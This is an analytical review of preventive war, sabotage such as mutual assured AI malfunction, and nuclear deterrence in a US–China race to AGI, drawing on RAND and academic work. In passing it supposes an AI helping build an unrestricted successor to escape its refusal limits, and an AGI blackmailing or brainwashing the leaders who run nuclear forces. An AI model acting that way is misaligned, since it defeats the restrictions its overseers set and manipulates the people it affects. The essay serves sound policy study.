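In their basic model of tying hands, a promise is believable only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as what an aggressive government would gain from domination. A penalty of 20 units would restrain a government that valued domination at 15 units, but not one that valued it at 100. The rival cannot use the promise to tell them apart, because both would make it to avoid a war. A penalty of at least 100 units would restrain either government, but the rival still wouldn't know which one was in power.

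Patell and Guest name the two weaknesses of an American promise described earlier. They call the first, that penalties become trivial, the power-shift problem, and the second, that leaders change, the type-shift problem. The power-shift problem is especially serious for tied hands, because AGI could also increase the gains from domination.

A reducible cost might work better than a pledge because it does not depend on voters or foreign governments to punish a broken promise. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them. But an American government with overwhelming military power might retake the chips by force, although it would have to do so while attacking its rival.

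The other approach is a foreclosure guarantee, which would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten its rivals' survival. AI systems might lack the necessary capabilities, or refuse to use them for that purpose. Weapons might have built-in controls that let them fire only in response to an attack. If rivals were sure the guarantee would hold, they would have no reason to fear American dominance.

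Patell and Guest see serious technical difficulties. Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse requests reliably. Rivals would have to check the systems they knew about and be confident that there were no secret ones. An AI that refused to design weapons might still make scientific discoveries that people could use to build them. It might also help develop a successor without the same restrictions.

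Patell and Guest expect a rival's uncertainty to make reassurance easier. Suppose, for example, that China's leaders see a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 40 per cent chance that the United States would gain it if so, and a 50 per cent chance that the United States would then use it to threaten China's survival. Multiplied together, these estimates put the overall danger at 10 per cent. If China's leaders would risk war only when the danger exceeded 8 per cent, American restraint would need to lower the last estimate only modestly. Lowering it from 50 to 30 per cent would reduce the overall danger to 6 per cent.

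If a rival were certain that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage, the overall danger would be 50 per cent, and restraint would have to reduce the rival's fear of hostile use to 8 per cent. Patell and Guest think their measures would probably be insufficient when a rival is confident both that the United States will become dominant and that it will use its dominance aggressively. They say a believable commitment might still be possible, but only with a major policy effort and technical breakthroughs.

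Even when rivals are less certain, some of the measures could backfire. New limits on secret weapons programmes, for instance, might lead rivals to think that the United States was close to developing powerful new weapons. Patell and Guest also think it very unlikely that the United States would currently accept their strongest proposals, such as putting major assets under foreign control.

They do suggest some measures that would be easier to introduce. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how its AI systems should behave, give Congress a larger role in decisions to use force, and hold regular talks with its rivals. They expect no single measure to be enough, but think several together might be enough for a rival that still had doubts. The measures would have to be in place early, because visible evidence of an intelligence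 explosion could remove those doubts.

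## The view that rivals will use sabotage and pressure instead of war

A government that does not believe its rival's promises can try to slow the rival down without fighting. It can steal research, disrupt computer systems, restrict the sale of chips or threaten harsher action. Some analysts expect governments under pressure to act preventively to rely mostly on such measures. They accept that fear of permanent subjugation could drive a government to act, but think it would try these less drastic options first and might never resort to war.

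In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller gives a reason to expect rivals to choose sabotage and pressure over war. Major wars between great powers are the easiest attacks to deter, because it is obvious how much the attacker would lose. Smaller attacks may look safer, cheaper or easier to hide, so threats do less to prevent them.

In RAND's *Heeding the Risks* (2025), Mueller classifies the ways a state might respond if a rival seemed about to win the race to AGI, or if the state had won and others were challenging its lead. Mueller focuses on preventive actions against AI programmes, and draws on past power shifts and the spread of nuclear weapons to identify what would lead governments to take them.

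Mueller's later chapter describes how these actions differ. An attacker might target hardware and its supporting infrastructure, AI models, or people such as researchers and investors. Some attacks are far more outrageous than others, which affects how the victim responds. The victim might never learn who launched a cyberattack, though no state could bomb American data centres anonymously. But attacks small enough to hide may do less damage.

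### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set out the theory of mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They named the theory after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which either side would bring about its own ruin by attacking.

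Proponents of this view reason that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate every other state, while a state that built it and lost control could destroy them all. Rivals would lose either way, so they would disable any such project before it succeeded. Because governments can foresee this, none would dare make an open bid for dominance.

In their AI Frontiers essay, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argue that such sabotage is feasible. The largest data centres are hard to put underground because they are so big and give off so much heat, security at most AI laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could fix these weaknesses only by spending time and money that it would rather use to get ahead.

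The theory includes a ladder of increasingly severe measures. It starts with espionage and covert sabotage, then moves to open sabotage such as an acknowledged cyberattack, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting low gives the rival a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether a mild measure is enough. But the last step is war, so sabotage replaces war in this theory only if the two sides stop escalating before they reach it.

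Hendrycks and Khoja propose several ways to keep rivals from escalating too far. Governments would tell each other which AI projects they could not tolerate, above all fully autonomous AI research, and how they might respond. They would allow inspections of data centres and avoid protecting their own projects so heavily that a rival took it as a bid for dominance. These measures are meant to give governments some years to agree on something they can verify more reliably.

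Oscar Delaney of IAPS reviewed the debate in December 2025 and separated the prediction that rivals will behave this way from the recommendation that they should. He divides the prediction into three claims, taking the United States as the leader:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. Delaney thinks this about 70 per cent likely.
2. If so, China attacks American AI development and delays it by at least six months. He puts this at about 60 per cent.
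3. If both hold, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war. He puts this at about 60 per cent too.

Multiplied together, the three figures give about a 25 per cent chance that the prediction comes true. The chance that China would mount a damaging attack is 42 per cent (0.7 × 0.6), and the chance that it would do so and the United States would refuse to back down is 17 per cent (0.42 × 0.4). War would be most likely in these last cases, but the United States might simply repair the damage and carry on, so the 17 per cent is not an estimate of the chance of war. Delaney expects China to be much less willing to use missiles than cyberattacks, and less willing still to use nuclear weapons, so most of the 42 per cent would presumably consist of measures short of war.

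### Why critics doubt that it would be stable

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney compare the proposal with nuclear deterrence and find that it lacks most of what made deterrence effective.

| Question | Nuclear deterrence | Sabotage of AI projects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What provokes a response? | A nuclear attack | No agreed level of AI progress |
| Can the other side see it coming? | Usually | Perhaps not, if a project is secret or dispersed |
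| Who is responsible? | Clear | Often unclear |
| Would the response work? | Almost certainly | Uncertain, because a developer can rebuild or move |
| Do both sides understand the rules? | Yes | Not yet |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong standard. Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, whereas sabotage would come before the rival's project succeeded, and the prospect of sabotage could deter a developer even if nobody could trace the saboteur. They add that a threat can work even if it is vague. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. The generals have not defined "sufficiently", yet no rival has tested the threat by shutting down the power grid.

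This is a fair answer to whether sabotage could deter a developer. It is less helpful on the risk of war, which depends on how the victim responds. A victim that cannot identify its attacker might do nothing, or it might blame the wrong country.

Michael Mazarr of RAND, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that the threat isn't credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He adds that neither would know when the decisive moment had come, so each would watch the other's programme with growing suspicion and might misread it and attack. He also thinks MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence, which kept the peace because neither side could strike first and escape retaliation. MAIM would make the threat of striking first a permanent policy.

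David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raises an objection more directly relevant to escalation in *Refining MAIM* (2025), arguing that sabotage would probably delay an AI programme without stopping it. Developers could restore an earlier version of a damaged model, and an attack on hardware would be unlikely to reach all of it. A government that expected superintelligence to bring it permanent security might accept the delay and continue.

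To deter such a government, a rival would have to threaten something besides the AI programme. Abecassis describes this as a move from deterrence by denial, which makes an action likely to fail, to deterrence by punishment, which threatens harm even if the action succeeds. Punishment tends to be more dangerous because the conflict spreads to new targets. He also finds the plan for inspections circular, because states would use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections they could not tell when to carry out the threat.

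Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined state might continue despite sabotage. They say the attacks would still slow it down and make its intentions plain, after which other states could consider "sober next steps". They do not say what those steps would be, but only more forceful measures remain on the ladder, so even on their view failed sabotage could lead to something worse.

### Whether sabotage would take the place of war

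The simplest reason to prefer sabotage to war is that a state loses less by it. In the first section's example, this made sabotage the better choice unless leaders were fairly confident that the rival would become dominant.

Secrecy can help both sides. A victim that lacks proof, or keeps its proof to itself, faces less public demand for revenge. An attacker can also halt a covert campaign as part of a bargain, but it cannot undo a missile strike that has killed people. Delaney thinks China would probably begin with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate before a full war.

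A trailing state might also be able to copy the leader. Mueller suggests that China could be content to let the United States reach AGI first if China expected to put the technology to better use. Stealing research would then be a priority, and attacking American laboratories could be counterproductive. Wildeford and Delaney put China only about six months behind in 2025, and thought it could very probably steal an American model. Successful copying does more to prevent war than sabotage does, because it removes the gap that makes the trailing state afraid.

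Copying may not always be enough. China has fewer advanced chips, partly because of American export controls, so it might not be able to run a stolen model on a large enough scale to compete. A six-month gap could also grow once AI systems do most of the research.

Mueller thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident. If that is right, sabotage can lead to war only if a government decides to escalate, and that government would have all the usual reasons not to. But a government could still decide to escalate because it is mistaken about who attacked or what the attacker intended.

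Two tabletop exercises about advanced AI, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, offer a little evidence. Abecassis reports that players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's programmes in secret. This slowed AI development on both sides, but he had not yet seen sabotage, or even physical strikes, stop it. He warns that the sample is small. The games suggest that two rivals can tolerate a good deal of sabotage, but also that a government which believed it had to stop its rival completely would find sabotage inadequate.

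In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) uses game theory to explain why sabotage might become routine. Root begins with a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they cooperated. With invented payoffs, the United States and China might each gain 3 units if neither sabotaged the other and 1 unit if both did. If only one did, it would gain 4 and its victim nothing. China then does better by choosing sabotage whether the United States refrains from it (4 units instead of 3) or not (1 instead of 0). The same is true for the United States, so both choose sabotage and gain 1 unit each instead of 3.

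Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the possibility of preemptive strikes, and finds that each makes the rivalry less stable. The result for repeated rounds is discouraging, because repetition often helps players cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The model gives some support to the prediction that rivals will sabotage each other, but none to the prediction that they will go no further. In another version, dangers to both countries, such as the misuse of AI, create conditions for cooperation.

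Sabotage could provoke the war it was supposed to avoid. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese government planning to cripple an American AI project would have to guess whether its operation was damaging enough to qualify. Hendrycks and Khoja cite this vague threat as successful deterrence, but it also makes sabotage riskier for the saboteur, who might choose operations too mild to achieve much.

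Sabotage might also only postpone war. A trailing state that uses the extra time to catch up loses its reason to fight, but one that falls further behind faces the same choice later, against a rival that has probably improved its defences. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of either disrupting their rivals or stealing their best models. China has a better chance of catching up, so the case that sabotage will replace war is stronger for China than for Russia.

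Because sabotage takes few resources, governments would also use it in disputes that would never have led to war. Imagine 100 episodes in which a rival's progress alarms a government, and suppose that 4 would end in preventive war if sabotage were impossible. Now suppose that sabotage prevents 3 of those wars, but that governments also use it in 60 of the other 96 episodes. If each of these 60 operations has a 5 per cent chance of leading to war, they will cause 3 wars on average, leaving the expected total at 4. If the chance is 2 per cent, the expected total falls to 2.2. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how sabotage could prevent most deliberate preventive wars without making war much less likely overall.

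### Making an attack less worthwhile

A state that fears either sabotage or war can try to make both less attractive. Mueller describes three broad approaches.

The first, which he calls protect and preempt, aims to make an attack fail. A state can defend its AI facilities, conceal them, strengthen them or build enough spare capacity to survive the loss of some. The state pays most of the cost in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever is left unprotected. An attack that takes very few resources may be worth trying even with a tiny chance of success, so protection alone may not stop minor sabotage. The state can also strike first at the rival's means of attack, which could itself start a war.

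The second, threaten and respond, relies on retaliation. American and Chinese military power already discourages large strikes, but a nuclear threat is hard to believe as an answer to a minor or ambiguous attack. Threatening to damage the attacker's own AI programme may not deter much either. Mueller compares the exchange to giving up a rook to take a queen in chess, a trade that the side losing the AI race might gladly make. Threats of retaliation also work poorly against an attacker that expects to remain anonymous.

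The third approach, reassure and reward, makes peace more attractive. It could include joint development of AI or technology exchanges between American and Chinese companies, as well as the promises of restraint that Patell and Guest examine. Mueller cautions that rivals will believe actions more than words.

These approaches can conflict, because a state cannot protect its AI programme as fully as possible and also leave it exposed to reassure a rival. Hendrycks and Khoja want AI projects to remain vulnerable, because a rival that can still disrupt a project has less reason to panic about it. Mazarr prefers what he calls Resilient Equilibrium, in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. The United States would also improve its intelligence about Chinese AI, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and make its AI industry and wider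 society harder to disrupt.

Frelinger and Mueller also favour resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026). In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it and keeping the ability to respond, so that leaders need not fire their weapons at the first warning. The AGI Rideout strategy draws on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. If the American AI industry could survive an attack and keep working, a rival would gain less by attacking it. The strategy also includes countering an opponent's AI-enabled forces, which would make an opponent's breakthrough less threatening.

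Frelinger and Mueller want this protection however AI develops, so their strategy is useful even if nobody can predict when AGI will arrive or how much power it will bring. The strategy does less to reassure a rival that fears what the United States will do with AGI, because the rival cannot stop a resilient American programme.

Whether protection makes war a better option than sabotage depends on which attacks it defeats. In the first section's example, when leaders saw a 60 per cent chance of the rival's dominance, sabotage had a net gain of 10 units and war a net gain of 9. If better computer security cut sabotage's chance of success from 20 to 5 per cent, its net gain would fall to 1 unit, and war would become the better option. If the rival also dispersed its data centres, halving war's chance of success to 20 per cent, war would have a net loss of 3 units and sabotage would again be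 the better option, though barely worthwhile.

So protecting only against sabotage could push an attacker towards force. Delaney notes that someone who favoured MAIM might want to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that a worried rival could use cyberattacks instead of missiles. Resilience against physical attack does not have this drawback, because it makes war less useful and leaves milder options available. It would be the safer part of AGI Rideout to build first, though a state that neglected computer security would probably have its models stolen.

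### Evidence of substitution or escalation

Preventive war was unlikely anyway, so its absence would not show that sabotage had replaced it. It would be more informative to see what an attacker does when its sabotage fails or is exposed by the victim and it still fears losing the race. If it turned to theft, negotiation or faster development of its own AI, that would support the view that rivals use such measures instead of war, whereas open attacks on data centres would suggest that sabotage leads to escalation.

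The victim's response also matters. A government would be keeping the conflict below war if it repaired the damage and answered with sanctions or sabotage of its own, but not if it put its forces on alert or attacked targets unrelated to AI. Researchers could also compare the severity of attacks with the pace of AI progress over several years. If leaders grew more worried as AI advanced but the attacks did not become more severe, that would be a reason to think both sides recognised a limit.

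Records of government decisions would be better still, especially if they showed leaders setting aside plans for a military strike because they could use sabotage instead. Such records often stay secret for decades. War games could provide weaker evidence sooner, if researchers ran the same crisis with two sets of players and gave only one set the option of sabotage. If the players with that option started fewer wars, it would suggest that they were using sabotage in place of war, particularly if they had no realistic hope of catching up and the organisers let their first attempts at sabotage fail.

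## Whether nuclear weapons would still deter an attack

Rivals may limit themselves to sabotage because both fear where open war would lead. For the United States and China, the greatest fear is nuclear war. There are two arguments that nuclear weapons make preventive war unlikely. The first is that they deter an attack today, because China would put its own cities at risk by bombing an American AI programme, however much it feared that programme. The second is that nuclear weapons would still protect a state after it lost the race to AGI, so it would not need to attack to avoid losing.

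These claims depend on different arsenals. If China is falling behind, the first depends on American nuclear forces, which would only have to survive an attack by a China without AGI. The second depends on Chinese forces, which would have to survive anything an American AGI could devise. Most of the disagreement is about whether Chinese forces could do this, which is much harder to be sure of. In the inequality from the first section, the strength of American forces affects *r*, the risk of nuclear escalation, and *N*, the loss from it. How well Chinese forces would survive affects *p*, the chance of American dominance, and *L*, the loss if it happens.

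### Punishment without victory

James Fearon defends the second claim in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He starts from the strategist Thomas Schelling's observation that nuclear weapons were revolutionary because a state can use them on an enemy's population without first defeating its armed forces, rather than because of their huge destructive power.

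Before nuclear weapons, a state's safety from invasion depended on how its forces compared with the attacker's, and so on its population, economy and allies. North Korea, with a tiny economy and about 7 per cent as many people as the United States, would once have been helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Its nuclear weapons now make an invasion too dangerous, and the United States has had no noticeable ability to make the regime give them up, despite an enormous advantage in warheads, soldiers and wealth.

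Fearon concludes that even if AGI brought massive economic growth, it would not let a state conquer a nuclear-armed rival. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, reach a similar view on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Winter-Levy points out that the United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea but still have little power to coerce it on matters it cares about.

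Nuclear states can still fight each other, but Fearon thinks nuclear weapons change how the contest is decided. He compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, in which size and strength matter most, and a nuclear crisis to an auction. The bids are risks of escalation or limited nuclear strikes, and the side willing to go higher wins. A state losing on the battlefield can still bid higher, so what each side has at stake matters at least as much as its strength. If an American government with AGI tried to overthrow the Chinese leadership, the Chinese leaders would have more at stake and could probably outbid it.

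The auction gives weaker support to the first claim. A Chinese government that expected subjugation might bid very high to stop an American AI project, and Washington might bid high to defend it. Fearon accepts that nuclear war becomes more likely as states care more about the issue. How well nuclear weapons deter an attack therefore depends partly on whether the state falling behind expects its own nuclear weapons to protect it in the future.

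Even a surviving arsenal would not protect everything. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the stakes for Americans were too low to make a nuclear threat believable. If the United States lost the AGI race, they argue, it could still deter an invasion of its own territory, but probably not Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. The loser would keep its sovereignty but give up much of its influence abroad, which is a serious loss but a much smaller *L* than subjugation. Taiwan is the hard case, because Beijing considers the island part of China and might count losing it for good as more than a loss of influence.

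### The difficulty of a disarming strike

AGI could remove this protection by enabling either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence against retaliation. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, as predicting that an AI-enabled military advantage "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents". Goldstein and Salib attribute to him a scenario in which superintelligent systems use better sensors to find an enemy's nuclear weapons, and billions of tiny drones disable them.

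Fearon thinks both a disarming strike and a perfect defence are unlikely. An attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same moment. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to perform as planned in an operation nobody could rehearse at full scale. Even a very capable AGI could not reliably estimate the operation's chance of success.

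Suppose the attacker must destroy 100 targets and has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each. If these chances are independent, it has a 37 per cent chance of destroying them all (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9 per cent per target, the overall chance rises to 90 per cent. In practice the chances would not be independent, because a single good decoy design or a fault in the attacker's software could save many weapons at once. The attacker might not discover the problem until the missiles had landed.

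Tan gives a formula for how much an attacker would need to gain. Let *π* be the chance that a first strike succeeds, *D* the damage from retaliation if it fails, and *I* the cost of striking. The strike is worthwhile only if the prize is greater than

(*I* + (1 − *π*) × *D*) / *π*

With *D* at 200 units and *I* at 5, an attacker with an even chance of success would need a prize of 210 units, more than the damage it was risking. At 90 per cent it would need about 28 units, and at 99 per cent only 7. A small error in *π* can therefore greatly change the prize required, and Fearon argues that nobody could measure *π*. Tan argues that the AGI race has no such restraint, because the loser could not retaliate against a winner that dominated it in every domain. This assumes that the loser's nuclear deterrent has already failed, which is the point in dispute.

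Fearon draws on a stronger technical argument from *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), by Edward Geist of RAND. To find hidden weapons, an attacker must combine readings from many sensors into one accurate picture, a task known as sensor fusion. According to Fearon, Geist thinks results in theoretical computer science show that AGI could not do this well enough for a disarming strike, because the attacker would be missing too much information and the problem grows too fast for any computer to solve. The defender can make it harder still by adding decoys. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go as far as Geist, though he agrees that the problem is extremely difficult.

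Geist also expects AI to help the side that is hiding. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point describes how AI could insert fake images into satellite feeds or direct underwater drones to behave like missile submarines. Geist calls the result a "deception-dominant world" and admits that its consequences are unclear. According to the article, governments that cannot tell how many enemy weapons are real will probably build more weapons and spy more aggressively. But the same uncertainty would make a first strike less tempting.

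Fearon argues that a defender could also use chance to stay unpredictable. If a general chose between plans by tossing a coin in private, even a superintelligence would lack the information needed to predict the choice. Fearon has no answer to an AGI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders and the people who run its nuclear forces, but he doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the five worst problems in that case.

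### What AI could change

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Radar barely penetrates seawater, the ocean is noisy, and Winter-Levy says that nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI might help find them by combining sonar readings with tiny magnetic disturbances and satellite images of wakes on the surface. Submarines can become vulnerable for a time, as the Soviet Union's did from the 1960s to the 1980s. The US Navy was good at tracking them because they were relatively noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean, but it was never able to find them all at once.

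Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, thinks a country with a large AI lead could track an enemy's submarines. Large constellations of radar and laser satellites would search the oceans for them, and underwater drones would follow those the satellites found. Pimpale accepts that satellites alone would reveal submarines only temporarily, so continuous tracking would depend on the drones. The radar satellites could also find mobile launchers on land.

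In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) also sees a difficulty with using drones to track submarines, because drones are small, have limited power and cannot communicate easily under water. Tracking submarines would take so many sensors that batteries and electronics would have to improve along with AI. A country could also make its submarines harder to track by playing recordings of them through underwater loudspeakers. In a footnote, Fearon relays a suggestion that countries worried about submarines being detected in the oceans could put their missile submarines in large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal.

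Mobile launchers, large trucks that carry nuclear missiles, are more exposed. Both China and Russia use them. Winter-Levy notes that armies parade them in public, which provides pictures for training an AI system to recognise them in satellite images. An attacker would not need their exact positions if it could shrink the search area enough to bombard all of it. Lalwani suggests simple remedies, such as netting over roads and dummy launchers. Horowitz adds that a launcher may move while the attacker is passing its location to its own forces and waiting for the weapons to arrive.

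An attacker could try to stop the order to fire nuclear weapons instead of destroying the weapons. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to disable a rival's command system, and the hardest to assess. The American system has more than 150 parts, from satellites to command posts. But an attacker could not test its malware on the real network without risking discovery, and a discovered test might look like the start of a war. Fearon thinks the effect would be temporary anyway, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. Some countries have prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country.

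Missile defence could compensate for an imperfect first strike by stopping the few weapons that survived. Today's defences are far from able to do this against a large arsenal. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over twenty years and stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not an attack on the scale Russia could launch. To evade defences, a state can add cheap decoys or use missiles that change course. Fearon adds that if missiles stopped working, a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's cities. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile shield would stop.

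Pimpale replies that AI could make interceptors cheaper than the missiles they stop. Adding a missile has always cost less than stopping one. In Pimpale's example, the missile costs $1 million and the interceptor $10 million. If only one side had AI that could do most of the design and engineering, its interceptors might cost $100,000 each, and it would be worth building thousands of them.

This example requires a hundredfold fall in price, but Pimpale predicts only a tenfold fall in the cost of military hardware by the mid-2030s. A tenfold fall would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile, and cheap decoys would still favour the side launching missiles. Even a tenfold fall looks ambitious. Research and administration account for half to two-thirds of spending at the two space-launch companies that Pimpale uses as evidence, so if AI made all of that free,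 costs would fall to between a third and a half of their present level. The rest of the saving would have to come from materials, components and production.

Pimpale also argues that more accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which might reduce deaths in a first strike from millions to tens of thousands. That would weaken the moral objection to using nuclear weapons first. *Emerging technologies and the future of strategic stability* raises the possibility that conventional weapons guided by AI could threaten mobile nuclear forces, so that an attacker would not have to use nuclear weapons.

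A leading state might attack without expecting to destroy every weapon. Winter-Levy describes a long dispute among nuclear strategists, in which most academics hold that destroying 90 per cent of an arsenal achieves little because the remaining 10 per cent would still be devastating. But American policy has long assumed that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. On that view, AGI could make war more attractive by reducing *N*, the loss from retaliation, even if it never made a disarming strike certain. In the first section's example, the expected benefit of war was 12 units. If AGI cut *N* from 200 units to 20, a state would gain from war even with a 30 per cent chance of retaliation, because its expected losses would be 5 + 0.3 × 20 = 11 units. This danger comes mainly from a state that already has AGI and wants to remain the only one.

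Patell and Guest report that Coates, in forthcoming work, considers it technically unlikely that a country would gain a decisive strategic advantage by being the only one with powerful AI. Oscar Delaney of IAPS thinks that even an attack aided by an early superintelligence would probably leave the other side with dozens of warheads it could use to retaliate. He also distinguishes a decisive advantage from an overwhelming one, which would let a state defeat any rival with negligible harm to itself. If a few Chinese warheads might still reach American cities, the United States could have a decisive advantage and still have good reason not to use it.

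### Whether countermeasures would arrive in time

Most of the defences described so far take time to put in place. Winter-Levy says the outcome depends on how fast AI progress turns into military advantage and how fast threatened states adapt. If they adapt more slowly, a state could be vulnerable for months or years even though an effective countermeasure exists.

*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) illustrates how slowly nuclear forces change. Work on the first of a new class of American missile submarines formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the navy plans to use the class until late in the century. If AI greatly accelerated research on detecting submarines, the design could be out of date long before then.

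The satellites, drones and interceptors that Pimpale describes would also take years to produce, and rivals would see them being launched or deployed. Many of the defender's measures are quicker. China could drive its launchers faster, move them more often and build decoys without matching American AI. A breakthrough that needed no new equipment would be the most dangerous. Winter-Levy gives the example of an AI system that finds launchers in data the United States already collects. China might not learn about such a system until a crisis. Even then, American leaders would have to start a nuclear attack based on the output of a system that nobody had tested in war.

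The fastest measures a frightened government could take are often the most dangerous. Goldstein and Salib suggest that such a government might let more people order a nuclear launch, or build a "dead hand" system that fires automatically if its leaders die. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic version. Rendall and colleagues think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. North Korea announced in 2022 that it would strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system, according to the Modern War Institute article.

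Horowitz expects these choices to depend on how much a government trusts its second-strike forces. One that trusts them can keep people in charge and wait until AI systems are shown to be reliable, while one that doubts them has more reason to accept an unreliable system to gain speed. Horowitz writes about particular military uses of AI and does not assess AGI. He says that AI would threaten second-strike forces more if it and related technologies advanced faster than most experts assume.

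These countermeasures affect the risk of preventive war in opposite ways. An automatic launch system should deter a deliberate attack by making it more frightening, but it also makes an accident more likely to become a nuclear war. If the slower countermeasures came too late, the state falling behind might act before its deterrent failed. Pimpale thinks sabotage, or even strikes on data centres, would work only if the state acted before the AI gap grew too large.

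### Nuclear-armed states that were attacked

The first claim, that nuclear weapons deter an attack today, can be checked against a longer record, which shows that they have not always deterred one. MercoPress (2026) lists several attacks on nuclear-armed states, and there have been more in recent wars.

| Attack | Did the attacker have nuclear weapons? | Apparent aim | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
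| Egypt and Syria on Israel, 1973 | No | Recover land lost in 1967 | Conventional war |
| Argentina on the Falkland Islands, 1982 | No | Seize a remote British territory | Britain retook the islands by conventional means |
| Pakistan in Kargil, 1999 | Yes | Hold positions on the Indian side of the line dividing Kashmir | India drove the troops back without crossing the line |
| India on Pakistan, May 2025 | Yes | Punish Pakistan for a terrorist attack | Pakistani conventional strikes, then a ceasefire |
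| Ukraine on Russian bomber bases, June 2025 | No | Weaken forces used against it | Drones and missiles against Kyiv |
| Iran on Israel, 2026 | No | Retaliate for American and Israeli attacks | Conventional war |

Ukraine's operation is the hardest case to reconcile with nuclear deterrence, because it struck nuclear forces directly. Ukrainian agents hid drones in trucks near Russian air bases. By Ukraine's estimate, the drones damaged 41 aircraft, including at least ten bombers that they destroyed. Russia had warned that an attack on its strategic forces could provoke a nuclear response, but it retaliated with 400 drones and 40 missiles, none of them nuclear.

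In *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026), Rose Gottemoeller, a former American and NATO official, argues from such cases that "nuclear deterrence is not working" and that attackers have learned that nuclear states are very unwilling to use their weapons. She wants those states to spend more on protecting their bases and less on modernising their arsenals.

Gottemoeller's own exceptions matter most for a war between the United States and China. Russia has avoided attacking NATO territory throughout the war in Ukraine, even though NATO countries supply Ukraine with weapons. NATO has increased its help gradually to avoid provoking Russia. She suggests that the size of the American and Russian arsenals may explain this caution. China's arsenal is smaller but growing quickly, and China and the United States could each destroy some of the other's cities.

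None of the attackers in the table was trying to destroy or conquer a nuclear-armed state's homeland. Egypt and Syria fought for land that Israel had occupied six years earlier, and Argentina seized islands thousands of miles from Britain. Ukraine and Iran were already under attack, so restraint would not have brought them peace. The two cases in which both sides had nuclear weapons were the most limited in territory or time. These wars support the view of Patrick Cronin of the Hudson Institute that nuclear weapons may still deter large-scale war without preventing smaller conflicts.

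A strike on data centres would partly fit that pattern, since it could be brief, use conventional weapons and avoid seizing territory or overthrowing the rival's government. In other ways it would be much more provocative than Kargil. The attacker would be bombing the rival's homeland to deprive it permanently of a great advantage, and might hit power stations or other facilities that the rival's armed forces also needed. The victim would have to judge whether more strikes would follow.

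The record does not prove that such attacks are safe. In May 2025 Pakistan's prime minister called a meeting of the body that oversees the country's nuclear weapons, as Albertson, Amato and colleagues note in a paper for the Atlantic Council. Gottemoeller believes that Vladimir Putin came close to using nuclear weapons in the early months of the war in Ukraine. Six conflicts are also too few to rule out a high risk. Even if each had carried a 39 per cent chance of nuclear use, there would have been a 5 per cent chance of getting through all six without it (0.61⁶). The true risk was probably far lower, but governments choose attacks that they expect will not bring nuclear retaliation, so the next attack may be riskier than those already tried.

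### How much nuclear risk is enough

The inequality shows what deterrence would require if leaders feared domination as much as nuclear war. *L* then equals *N*, and dividing both sides by *N* leaves

*s* × *p* > *C*/*N* + *r*

as the condition for an attack to be worthwhile. If the direct cost *C* is small compared with nuclear war, deterrence depends on whether *r* is greater than *s* × *p*. The chance that an attack leads to nuclear war must exceed the chance that it prevents the rival's dominance.

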